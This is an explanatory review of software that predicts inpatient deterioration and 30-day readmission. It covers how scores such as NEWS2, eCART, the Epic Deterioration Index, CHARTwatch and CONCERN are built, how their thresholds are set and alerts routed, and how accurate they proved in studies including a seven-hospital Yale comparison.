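# Predicting patient deterioration and readmission in hospitals: systems in use, evaluations and the need for explanation

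## Patient deterioration, readmission and how predictions of them are measured

Hospitals use software to estimate the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate unexpectedly and the risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. The software uses the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of vital signs, laboratory results, notes and orders, to calculate a score for staff to act on. Clinicians and researchers still disagree about how much these scores help and whether doctors and nurses need reasons along with them.

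### The ward and the rapid response team

Intensive care units (ICUs) monitor patients continuously. On ordinary wards in western hospitals, a nurse or healthcare assistant takes patients' vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level) every four to six hours, according to Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*. Some hospitals base the interval on the patient's condition. The hospital in *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* used an early warning score, a number that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration. Staff had to take a full set of readings every 30 minutes for patients with the highest scores and every 12 hours for those with the lowest.

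Staff often fall behind such schedules. In *Nurses' 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations*, Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) examined three years of records from 32 wards of one English hospital, for only those high-risk patients who were due a check at least every four hours. Of 184,628 checks, 53% were late and 44% were late enough for the researchers to count them as missed (the 53% probably includes the 44%). Some of the gaps may have been deliberate, since nurses in an earlier study said they sometimes let patients sleep.

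Even checks done on time can miss deterioration. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier work in which surgical patients wore monitors that staff could not see. Four-hourly rounds missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen level stayed below 90% for a full hour. *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* (Zamò, Fonda and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% of patients whose hearts stop in hospital have at least one abnormal vital sign between four hours and one hour beforehand. The other 41% do not, which limits what any score based on those readings can achieve.

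When someone notices that a ward patient is getting worse, they can call a rapid response team of staff with critical care skills. In the 23 European studies that Zamò and colleagues reviewed, ward staff called the team because a vital sign or a combined score had crossed a set limit, or because they were worried. The team usually included a doctor and a nurse, often from intensive care. In the few studies that recorded times, the team arrived within about five minutes and stayed for about half an hour. They gave oxygen, fluids and drugs, supported the patient's breathing, put in venous lines and attempted resuscitation if the heart had stopped.

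In *Development and internal validation of prediction models for ICU-level intervention*, Shimauchi, Nishino and colleagues (2026) followed 533 patients after such a call at a Tokyo hospital. Within 24 hours, 57% had started on organ support, such as a ventilator or drugs to maintain blood pressure, and within 14 days, 28% had died. The critical care guideline *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand, Sebat and Wax, 2024) strongly recommends hospital-wide teams with explicit criteria for calling them.

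Specialists divide this arrangement into an afferent limb, which identifies the patient and calls for help, and an efferent limb, the team that responds. According to the review *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, the afferent limb can fail because staff do not detect an abnormal sign, do not record it, or do not act on it once it is recorded. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* reports that staff failed to respond to documented warning signs in about 22% of rapid response calls.

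Better detection does not guarantee a better response. Khanna and colleagues found that a ward can receive far more warnings without a clear change in what happens to its patients. In their trial, two surgical wards alternated every four weeks between ordinary rounds and wrist monitors that sent alerts to nurses' phones. Among 798 higher-risk patients, those with live alerts spent less of their first 48 hours with low oxygen (a median of 71 minutes against 104). Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not fall significantly, and neither did ICU transfers or deaths. There were only 11 deaths in all, too few to determine whether the alerts affected mortality.

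### What counts as deterioration

Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a definition of patient deterioration as "an acute worsening of a patient’s clinical status" that substantially raises the short-term risk of death or serious harm. Estimates of the share of inpatients affected range from 3% to 9%. Health records have no entry for "acute worsening", and a computer model needs an event with a recorded time, so developers use stand-ins such as death, cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care and sometimes the rapid response call itself. Across 37 articles on algorithms that hospitals had tried out on live data, van der Vegt and colleagues counted 21 combinations of these outcomes. Three quarters of the articles used ICU transfer, 61% used death in hospital and 36% used cardiac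 arrest.

The choice of outcome changes what the model predicts. Cardiac arrest is unambiguous but rare, at one to six per 1,000 admissions. Death is also unambiguous, but it includes patients receiving palliative care, whom nobody intends to rescue. ICU transfer is common enough to train a model on, but Shimauchi and colleagues point out that it depends on whether a bed is free, on local policy and on the judgement of the doctor on duty. It also misses many of the sickest patients. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* cites a European study of surgery in which 73% of the patients who died in hospital had never been in intensive care.

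*Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* counts rapid response calls as an outcome, alongside ICU transfer and cardiac arrest. A model trained on these calls partly learns when the staff of one hospital decide to call for help. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of patient, the model may overlook those patients too.

Most developers merge several events into one outcome. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* uses the example of COVID-19 patients to argue that this makes sense when the decision is the same whichever event is coming. The merged outcome still mainly reflects its most common event. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) studied 362,926 hospital stays and defined deterioration as either death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to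 intensive care. Of the 16,693 stays with deterioration, 13,179 (79%) involved a transfer, so a score that does well on this measure is mostly good at predicting transfers.

Different outcomes can also have different warning signs. In the Tokyo patients, a faster heart rate was linked to death within 14 days but not significantly to organ support within 24 hours. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was significantly linked to organ support but not to death.

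### Readmission within 30 days

A readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within a set time after discharge, usually 30 days. In the United States, the most important definition comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* counts returns to the same or another acute care hospital for any diagnosis, but excludes some planned returns.

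CMS counts readmissions because rates differ between hospitals and because it regards many readmissions as avoidable through better discharge planning and communication. However, the measure does not separate avoidable readmissions from others. If a patient goes home after pneumonia and is admitted three weeks later with a broken hip, that counts as an unplanned readmission. A model trained on this outcome therefore has to predict chance events as well as the effects of poor aftercare.

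The other reason for counting readmissions is financial. Since October 2012 the programme has cut payments to hospitals with more unplanned readmissions than expected after heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, coronary bypass surgery, or hip and knee replacement. The cut applies to a hospital's base payments for all its patients in traditional Medicare, not just those with the listed conditions, and CMS caps it at 3%. Most hospitals lose some money, but usually far less than the cap. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the penalty applies to 2,832 hospitals, 83% of those eligible, and comes to about 0.48% of Medicare's payments to them, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's summary of the payment rules, *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The count now also includes patients on Medicare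 Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, and sepsis joins the list of conditions in fiscal 2030.

### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, of whom 30 will deteriorate. A score gives each patient a number, and staff receive an alert when the number passes a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alert. Specificity is the share of the other patients who do not. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the result is:

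| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event. Here it is 18 out of 115, or about 16%. It is this low because stable patients far outnumber unstable ones, so a 10% error rate among 970 stable patients produces 97 false alerts, while a 60% success rate among 30 unstable patients produces 18 true ones. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 60 true alerts and 90 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 40%. The value therefore depends on where the score is used, and a hospital with healthier patients will see more false alerts from the same software.

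Edelson and colleagues tested scores including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public points score based on vital signs. At a threshold of 5 points, 32% of hospital stays triggered at least one alert, and those stays included 84% of the deteriorations. Raising the threshold to 7 points reduced these shares to 14% and 67%. At the lower threshold, roughly one in eight flagged stays involved a deterioration, compared with between one in five and one in four at the higher threshold.

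The positive predictive value of a warning score depends on whether researchers count readings or hospital stays. When they counted each reading separately, NEWS at 5 points had a positive predictive value of 9.5%. Deterioration occurred in 4.6% of stays, but the study's figures imply that it followed within 24 hours of only about 1.1% of readings.

That 24-hour window is the prediction horizon, the time within which the event must happen for an alert to count as right. Developers of the systems reviewed by van der Vegt and colleagues set it at 12, 24 or 48 hours. Under a 24-hour horizon, an alert 30 hours before a cardiac arrest counts as a false alarm. Scores tend to become more accurate as the event approaches. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* found this for all three scores it tracked over time. But late warnings leave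 less time to act, and when a warning comes very early, the patient still looks well and the clinician has nothing obvious to treat.

The most common measure of accuracy, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing scores on the same patients, but Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* that it can make a score look better than it is when events are rare. One of their models had a high AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold that flagged the riskiest 5% of readings, it caught 52% of the readings that were followed by a deterioration, and about seven in eight of its flags were false.

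The AUROC also doesn't measure whether predicted risks are accurate as probabilities. If a model halved every patient's risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Shimauchi and colleagues tested calibration by sorting patients into tenths by predicted risk and comparing predictions with outcomes in each group. A single summary figure can be less informative. Kotula and colleagues describe their models as well calibrated, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 0.011 to 0.012. But a deterioration followed only about 1.2% of their readings, so predicting a 1.2% risk for every reading would have scored about the same.

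### Alert fatigue

In the 1,000-patient example, a nurse who answers every alert finds more than five stable patients for each one who is deteriorating. This may still be a good use of time, since a flagged patient is five times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient on the ward, but it does not feel that way to the nurse. Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond less, or later, as false alerts accumulate. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff will probably ignore a score with many false alarms, or that responding to it will take nurses and intensive care beds away from patients who need them more.

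Nearly all the groups in the review by van der Vegt and colleagues chose their alert threshold by asking how many alerts staff could manage, and ended up with between 3 and 10 a day per 100 patients. This limit determined sensitivity, which ranged from 25% to 63%. Several groups also silenced repeat alerts for 4 to 48 hours after the first. Both practices reduce staff workload but carry some risk for patients who worsen while their scores are below the threshold or their alerts are silenced.

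An alert counts as false if treatment prevented the event, a distortion known as intervention bias. It can also count as false if the patient got worse but recovered on the ward. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) drew on a review in which doctors read the charts of 3,995 stays that a commercial score had flagged as high risk. The doctors judged that 2,480 of the stays (62%) included a real deterioration, a much higher share than studies based on stand-in events usually report. The rest were false alarms, such as a heart rate that jumped because the patient had got out of bed.

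### What a clinician may ask of an alert

A nurse who knew that heart rate had set off that last alert could dismiss it in seconds. Without knowing, she has to work out why the software flagged this patient, and she may wonder why it did so now. The patient's condition may have changed in the past hour, or somebody may have just entered readings from the morning. Van der Vegt and colleagues list late data entry among the common obstacles to timely predictions.

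A general risk score also doesn't identify the cause of deterioration, and different causes need different treatments. In the study by Pulick and colleagues, doctors reviewed 622 deteriorating patients at one of the health systems and judged that 231 needed extra fluid quickly and 93 needed a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. Patients in either group could have the same high score. Three of the groups in van der Vegt and colleagues' review named the lack of a specific or effective action as a barrier, and three named a lack of trust among clinicians.

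Edelson and colleagues compared seven hospital campuses in one health system and found that the AUROC of a single proprietary score ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. A doctor deciding whether to trust the score at the weakest campus needs that campus's figure, because the system-wide average of 0.81 overstates how well the score performs there.

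## How hospital systems turn records into alerts and discharge plans

A deterioration alert begins when someone enters a reading in the patient's record. Software uses the reading to compute a score and sends a message to a member of staff if the score reaches a threshold. That person then has to decide whether to see the patient. Hospitals have built these steps in different ways, which affects how old the data are, how many people an alert interrupts and how much the recipient can find out about why it was sent.

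### A score that staff can add up by hand

NEWS2, the 2017 revision of NEWS, is simple enough to work out on paper. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), each of six measurements earns 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the normal range, and supplemental oxygen adds 2. Take a patient who is alert but feverish and breathing fast:

| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
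|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | Yes | Any | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 9 |

At 7 points or more, the College recommends an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, continuous monitoring and usually a move to a unit that offers closer care. This patient's total comes from five moderate abnormalities and the oxygen. A single reading worth 3 points would call for an urgent review by itself, but none of this patient's readings is that extreme.

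The score also determines when the next readings are due. The College's minimum is every 12 hours for a score of 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or 6, so patients with high scores have more recent data.

Anyone who reads the chart can see where the 9 points came from, but the score doesn't include chronic illness, blood tests or the oxygen flow rate. The patient gets 2 points for oxygen whether the flow is low or high. If a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen to hold the saturation at 94%, the total stays at 9 while the patient gets worse. The College does ask staff to write down the flow rate.

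On the standard NEWS2 scale, an oxygen saturation of 94% adds 1 point because it is too low. For patients whose lungs retain carbon dioxide, doctors aim for 88–92%, and NEWS2 has a separate scale on which 94% while on oxygen adds 1 point because it is too high.

### What the automated scores use

Kaiser Permanente, a health system that runs 21 hospitals in Northern California, uses a score called the Advance Alert Monitor. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe it as a logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

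log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. Like NEWS2, the model adds up contributions from its inputs. The College's experts adjusted the NEWS points by clinical opinion, whereas Kaiser's researchers fitted their weights to 649,418 past hospital stays, of which 19,153 included a deterioration. The inputs are vital signs, laboratory results, neurological status, chronic illnesses, time in hospital and the patient's wishes about resuscitation. Every hour the model estimates the risk of death on the ward or unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours.

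The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), a proprietary score from 0 to 100 built into the Epic health record, is also a regression, but an ordinal one, which handles outcomes with ranked levels. At Stanford Hospital it uses 31 clinical measures, as Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. It predicts rapid response calls and cardiac arrests as well as the ICU transfers and deaths that Kaiser's score predicts. Hospitals began using the EDI knowing little about it. In 2021 Epic had still not made its structure, parameters or training public, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*.

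eCART, a score sold by the company AgileMD, uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate is above 24. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. The current version has 97 inputs, including recent trends and nurses' assessments, according to Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The most important are the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, the heart rate and the percentage of oxygen the patient is breathing. This last input means that eCART can register the rising oxygen that NEWS2 misses. The disadvantage is that nobody can check the sum by hand.

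St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built its own system, CHARTwatch, for its general medicine ward. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its two-stage model. The first stage calculates a risk score from age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results using multivariate adaptive regression splines. This method fits lines that can bend, so a rise in heart rate from 110 to 130 can add more risk than a rise from 70 to 90. The second stage is a logistic regression that uses this score, the patient's starting score and the change between them. The team had also tried neural networks and other complex methods, but this simpler model did about as well.

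CHARTwatch also records whether staff took each measurement in the last six hours and how long ago they last took it. These inputs describe what staff do, and a doctor who orders an extra blood test may already be worried about the patient.

CONCERN, developed at two health systems in the north-eastern United States, takes this idea much further. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the model, which counted how often nurses entered vital signs and comments but ignored the values of the vital signs. It counted entries made at common times of day separately from those made at unusual times. Other inputs included whether a nurse had withheld a scheduled drug or given one prescribed as needed, and whether the nursing notes mentioned any of 21 topics, such as chest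 pain or an abnormal mental state.

CONCERN is based on the idea that nurses check a patient more often than the rules require when something worries them. Comments about oxygen saturation were a strong signal, and nurses explained that they often write one when they are increasing the oxygen to keep the reading normal. CONCERN can therefore detect the same hidden deterioration as eCART, but through the nurse's reaction to it.

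One weakness of CONCERN is that a nurse with too many patients may have no time for extra checks, since staff often fall behind even on the required ones. A nurse also can't learn much from CONCERN about her own patient that she doesn't already suspect. It is more likely to help by passing her concern on to colleagues, who rarely read her comments.

### Stale and faulty data

The Toronto data included a body temperature of 6,932 °C. Before computing a score, CHARTwatch replaces values outside the normal spread of past readings with the nearest plausible ones and fills gaps with the last known value. eCART treats impossible values as missing. Like CHARTwatch, it carries old results forward, but it drops blood gas and lactate results after 24 hours because doctors tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

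eCART leaves out readings that stream from a monitor until a health professional confirms them, according to AgileMD's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics reproduces. This keeps out false readings from a loose sensor, but the score has to wait for a busy nurse.

A frequently updated score can still be out of date. Stanford's EDI runs every 15 minutes, so if a nurse takes vital signs every four hours, the software computes 16 scores from each set. Unless a laboratory result or another entry arrives in between, the later scores add almost no new information. eCART instead calculates a score when staff record a vital sign.

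### Setting the threshold

Kaiser's alert goes off when the estimated risk of deterioration within 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold, the model produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of the deteriorations. Stanford chose an EDI of 65 after a local study found that this cutoff gave a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 20%. Other users of the same software have chosen different cutoffs, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists EDI thresholds from 41 to 69.

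Staff could easily misread an eCART score, which runs from 0 to 100, as a percentage risk of deterioration. AgileMD scales the score by specificity, so a score of 93 means that about 93% of readings without a later deterioration were lower. In Churpek and colleagues' older records, death or ICU transfer followed within 24 hours for only 9% of readings at or above 93, the default threshold for moderate risk, and for 14% of those at or above 97, the threshold for high risk. To reduce the confusion, eCART displays the odds of deterioration beside the score.

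In Toronto, clinicians told the developers that they would accept two false alerts for each true one. The developers set a threshold that gave slightly fewer false alerts than that on past data. In the first 19 months of use, 27% of the flagged stays included one of the events used to set the threshold, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. Intervention bias may account for some of the false alerts.

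### Who receives the alert

Kaiser first showed scores to clinicians on dashboards at two pilot hospitals, but stopped doing so when it extended the programme. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes the new arrangement, in which specially trained nurses watch the alerts from a remote site, day and night. When an alert arrives, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who can start a rescue plan, ask for a palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the chart to check that the hospital completes the steps.

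The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, says the remote nurse calls the rapid response nurse "as needed", so the remote nurse also filters alerts. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each. The filtering spares ward staff the false alarms that end with the chart review, but the hospital system has to pay for the remote nurses and needs rapid response nurses who have no regular patients.

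Stanford sends EDI alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor, who are supposed to meet and work through a checklist. RWJBarnabas Health, a system of 12 hospitals in New Jersey, chose not to alert them first. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it texts the rapid response team when the score reaches 60, because its leaders wanted to avoid delays and extra administrative work. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports 18% lower mortality with this arrangement.

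CHARTwatch sends its alerts to phones carried by the ward's medical teams and the nurse in charge. The ward averaged 84 patients and 2.6 phone alerts a day. Twice a day, the nurse in charge also receives an email with every patient's risk group, and uses it to assign high-risk patients to more experienced nurses and to avoid giving one nurse several of them. Once a day, the palliative care team gets a list of newly flagged patients and asks those patients' doctors whether a consultation would help.

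CONCERN, the early warning system that Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, shows a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name on the list that staff see when they log in. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the team sees the same icon. Because the icon does not interrupt staff, it avoids alert fatigue, but it works only if someone looks at the list and decides to act. It appears only after a patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

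At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, the software recalculates the risk every 20 minutes for patients on step-down units, which provide more intensive care than a ward but less than an ICU. The software pages the nurse in charge of the hospital's patient response team, the Duke Institute of Health Innovation (DIHI) explained in April 2026. After each page, it sends no more about that patient for six hours, a pause that the nurses helped to lengthen from four. Even so, the system sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 stays in its first 11 months, an average of nearly three for each flagged stay.

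CHARTwatch waits 48 hours, much longer than Duke's system, before it can send another alert about the same patient, and since March 2022 it has stopped after the fifth alert. While alerts are paused, the patient still appears as high risk in the emails and on the doctors' handover list. Duke's shorter pause means staff get a second warning sooner, but they are also paged more often about patients they have just seen.

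The steps after the page are clearest at Duke's hospital in Raleigh. A nurse reviews the chart and then briefly visits the patient. If the patient is actively getting worse, the nurse calls a rapid response and speaks to the senior doctor. If the nurse is only concerned, they tell the doctor on first call and the bedside nurse. In both cases, the nurse keeps the patient on a list for further visits over the next 24 hours.

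### Running silently before launch

Before launch, hospitals often run the software on live data while hiding its output from ward staff. This shows whether the data connections work and how many alerts the software would have sent. It is also a good time to measure accuracy, because unseen alerts cannot cause intervention bias, although ordinary treatment still can.

St. Michael's started its silent period in November 2019 and planned to launch four months later. The pandemic extended the period by six months, during which the hospital moved patients and created new care teams, so the developers had to make sure that the software still followed the right people. They also found two problems that they had not seen in past records. The hospital was switching to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which would have given a different number for the same patient. The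 database connections that supplied drug records and nurses' notes were unreliable. The team rescaled the troponin values and removed the drugs and notes from the model, with no loss of performance. It then launched with two of the ward's seven medical teams and added the rest over six weeks.

Duke checked its model's output throughout 2024 before going live in May 2025. It repeated the check at Duke Regional Hospital, where the software logged 119 would-be alerts from January to March 2026. Staff compared these with rapid response calls, ICU transfers and deaths to choose thresholds that would keep alerts to a number the hospital's nurses could handle. RWJBarnabas found during validation that its alerts were too sensitive and adjusted them.

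A silent test can't show how staff will respond. At St. Michael's, the protocol calls for staff to take vital signs every four hours after an alert. They took enough readings for about 65% of alerts in the first months and for 74% by the winter of 2021–22.

### What staff see about the reasons

| System | New score | First to receive the alert or score | What they see about the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
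| Advance Alert Monitor | Every hour | Remote nurse | The nurse reads the chart; ward staff do not see the score |
| EDI at Stanford | Every 15 minutes | Patient's nurse and doctor | Instructions to look for possible causes together |
| EDI at RWJBarnabas | About every 20 minutes | Rapid response team | The primary reason for the alert |
| eCART | When staff record a vital sign | Ward nurses and doctors | Score, odds, trend and colour |
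| CHARTwatch | Every hour | Medical team and nurse in charge | No reasons; a link to the protocol |
| CONCERN | Every hour | Everyone on the clinical team | A coloured icon; a double-click opens details of the prediction |
| Duke | Every 20 minutes | Response team nurse | No reasons; the risk level, the bed and the time of calculation |

The CHARTwatch message gives the patient's name and record number and states that the patient "is high risk for transfer to ICU or death". The developers wanted the message to be simple, and trained staff in how to respond. Duke sends a similar page, but its nurses and heart specialists are now evaluating additional flags meant to indicate why a patient may be deteriorating. Duke calls these flags clinical phenotypes, and nurses in Raleigh have also expressed interest in them.

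Several hospitals rely on staff to find the reason for an alert. Kaiser assigns this to a nurse who is not at the bedside, and Stanford assigns it to the two people who know the patient best. RWJBarnabas sends a short message with one reason, which may save the response team some of this work. But a score based on 31 inputs seldom has a single reason, and the input that contributes most to the score may not be the cause of the illness.

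### Scoring the risk of readmission

Readmission scores go through the same steps more slowly. The LACE index, which researchers in Ontario published in 2010, is the counterpart of NEWS2 in that staff can calculate it by hand. The name stands for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency visits. It estimates the risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. Take a patient with heart failure who goes home after five days:

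| Item | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 5 days | 4 |
| Acuity | Emergency admission | 3 |
| Comorbidity | Index of 2 | 2 |
| Emergency visits in the past six months | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

The maximum score is 19, and many hospitals treat 10 or more as high risk. The same patient would have scored 7 after one day in hospital, 8 after two and 9 after three, and reached 10 only on the fourth day. A planner who waits for a score of 10 would have one day left to make arrangements before the patient goes home.

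A Boston team published the HOSPITAL score in 2013 to predict potentially avoidable readmissions. It gives up to 13 points in total for low haemoglobin and low sodium at discharge, discharge from a cancer service, a procedure during the stay, an urgent admission, previous admissions in the past year and a stay of at least five days. If the patient in the example had normal blood results, no procedure, no cancer care and no admissions in the past year, the total would be 3, which is low risk. LACE would put the same patient on the high-risk list, so the choice of score decides who gets extra help.

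Epic also sells a readmission model that runs inside the record during the stay, so planners do not have to wait for discharge. It draws on diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and past hospital use. Staff can see the result in a column of the patient list and open a list of the inputs that contributed most. RWJBarnabas's chief medical officer told Becker's that the health system was already using similar tools for readmissions.

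The people who act on these scores are mostly case managers, discharge nurses, social workers and pharmacists. Before the patient leaves, they can check the medicines, arrange nursing at home and book a clinic appointment, and afterwards someone can phone the patient. Medicare's payment rules for transitional care management require the clinic to contact the patient within two business days of discharge and see them within 7 or 14 days, depending on how complex the case is.

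### Minutes on the ward and days at discharge

A deterioration alert may leave little time to act. At its high-risk threshold, eCART flagged patients a median of five hours before they died or went to intensive care, but at least a quarter of them were flagged with almost no notice. A nurse with so little time needs a reason that takes seconds to read, or none at all if the patient is plainly ill. Kaiser designed its alerts to give 12 hours' warning and does not require an immediate response, so a remote nurse can read the chart first.

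A discharge planner has time to read the chart, talk to the patient and phone the family. The reasons behind a LACE score are easy to see but not very useful to the planner, who can't change past emergency visits and could harm the patient by shortening the stay to lower the score. The planner needs to know whether the patient can afford the tablets, has someone at home and understands when to call for help, and has to ask because LACE includes none of this.

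## Accuracy of deterioration scores on past patient records

The simplest way to test a deterioration score is to run it on the records of past patients. Researchers compute the score for each moment of a stay, using only the data staff had entered by then, and check whether the patient died or went to intensive care within the prediction horizon. The test is an external validation if the records come from hospitals that did not supply data for developing the score. This design is cheap, poses no risk to patients and lets researchers compare several scores on the same people.

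### Six scores at seven hospitals

Edelson and colleagues tested six scores on records from the Yale New Haven Health System in Connecticut, covering March 2019 to November 2023. Three were proprietary: eCART, the EDI and the Rothman Index. A lower Rothman Index means a sicker patient. The other three were NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older points-based score that leaves out oxygen.

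The scores use different scales, so the researchers chose comparable thresholds. For moderate risk, they set each score's threshold to detect about the same share of deteriorations as a NEWS of 5. For high risk, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7. At these thresholds, a better score has a higher positive predictive value (PPV).

| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate risk | PPV, high risk | Median warning, moderate risk | Median warning, high risk |
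|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 28 hours | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 20 hours | 0 hours |
| EDI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 31 hours | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 26 hours | 5 hours |

The warning times need careful reading because the researchers counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. At the high-risk threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median warning time was zero. The researchers also measured from the first time a patient crossed the threshold. If a patient scored 5 on arrival, recovered and then collapsed four days later, that counted as four days' warning.

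eCART's advantage is large in terms of workload. At the moderate threshold, it flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. At the high threshold, it flagged 4,809 fewer stays and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues credit its boosted trees and its use of trends. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) gives an example of what a points chart misses: a heart rate that has climbed from 70 to 100 in four hours may be more worrying than a steady 100. Trends can also prevent false alarms about patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as those with long-standing kidney failure.

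More surprisingly, NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, had a higher AUROC than the EDI at all seven hospitals. At the moderate threshold, NEWS flagged 6,170 fewer stays than the EDI and detected 370 more deteriorations. At Stanford's chosen cutoff of 65, the EDI would have detected only 30% of the deteriorations at Yale.

Studies elsewhere have not all agreed. Edelson and colleagues cite three from other university hospitals, and the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS in two of them. One of these, from Vanderbilt University, counted rapid response calls as deterioration. If staff called the team partly because they had seen a high EDI, the score helped cause some of the calls it was supposed to predict.

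Two of the researchers have a financial interest in eCART, which performed best. Edelson owns equity in AgileMD, which sells it, and she and Churpek both reported a patent on it that earns royalties. The US National Institutes of Health paid for the study. The researchers calculated eCART and the points scores afterwards from stored data, whereas the hospitals' software had produced the EDI and Rothman figures at the time, with any delays and faults. This difference may have favoured eCART and NEWS. The gap between eCART and the other scores is probably too wide for this to explain fully, but a comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the products would be more convincing.

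### How many alerts staff can answer

NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index had almost identical AUROCs at Yale, but they suit different hospitals. *Partial VOROS* (2025) re-analysed the Yale results with limits on how many alerts staff could handle and what share of those had to be correct. NEWS2 did best when staff could handle few alerts and a high share had to be correct. When staff could handle equally few alerts but tolerate more false ones, the Rothman Index caught more deteriorations. NEWS did best once staff could respond to more than 5% of readings.

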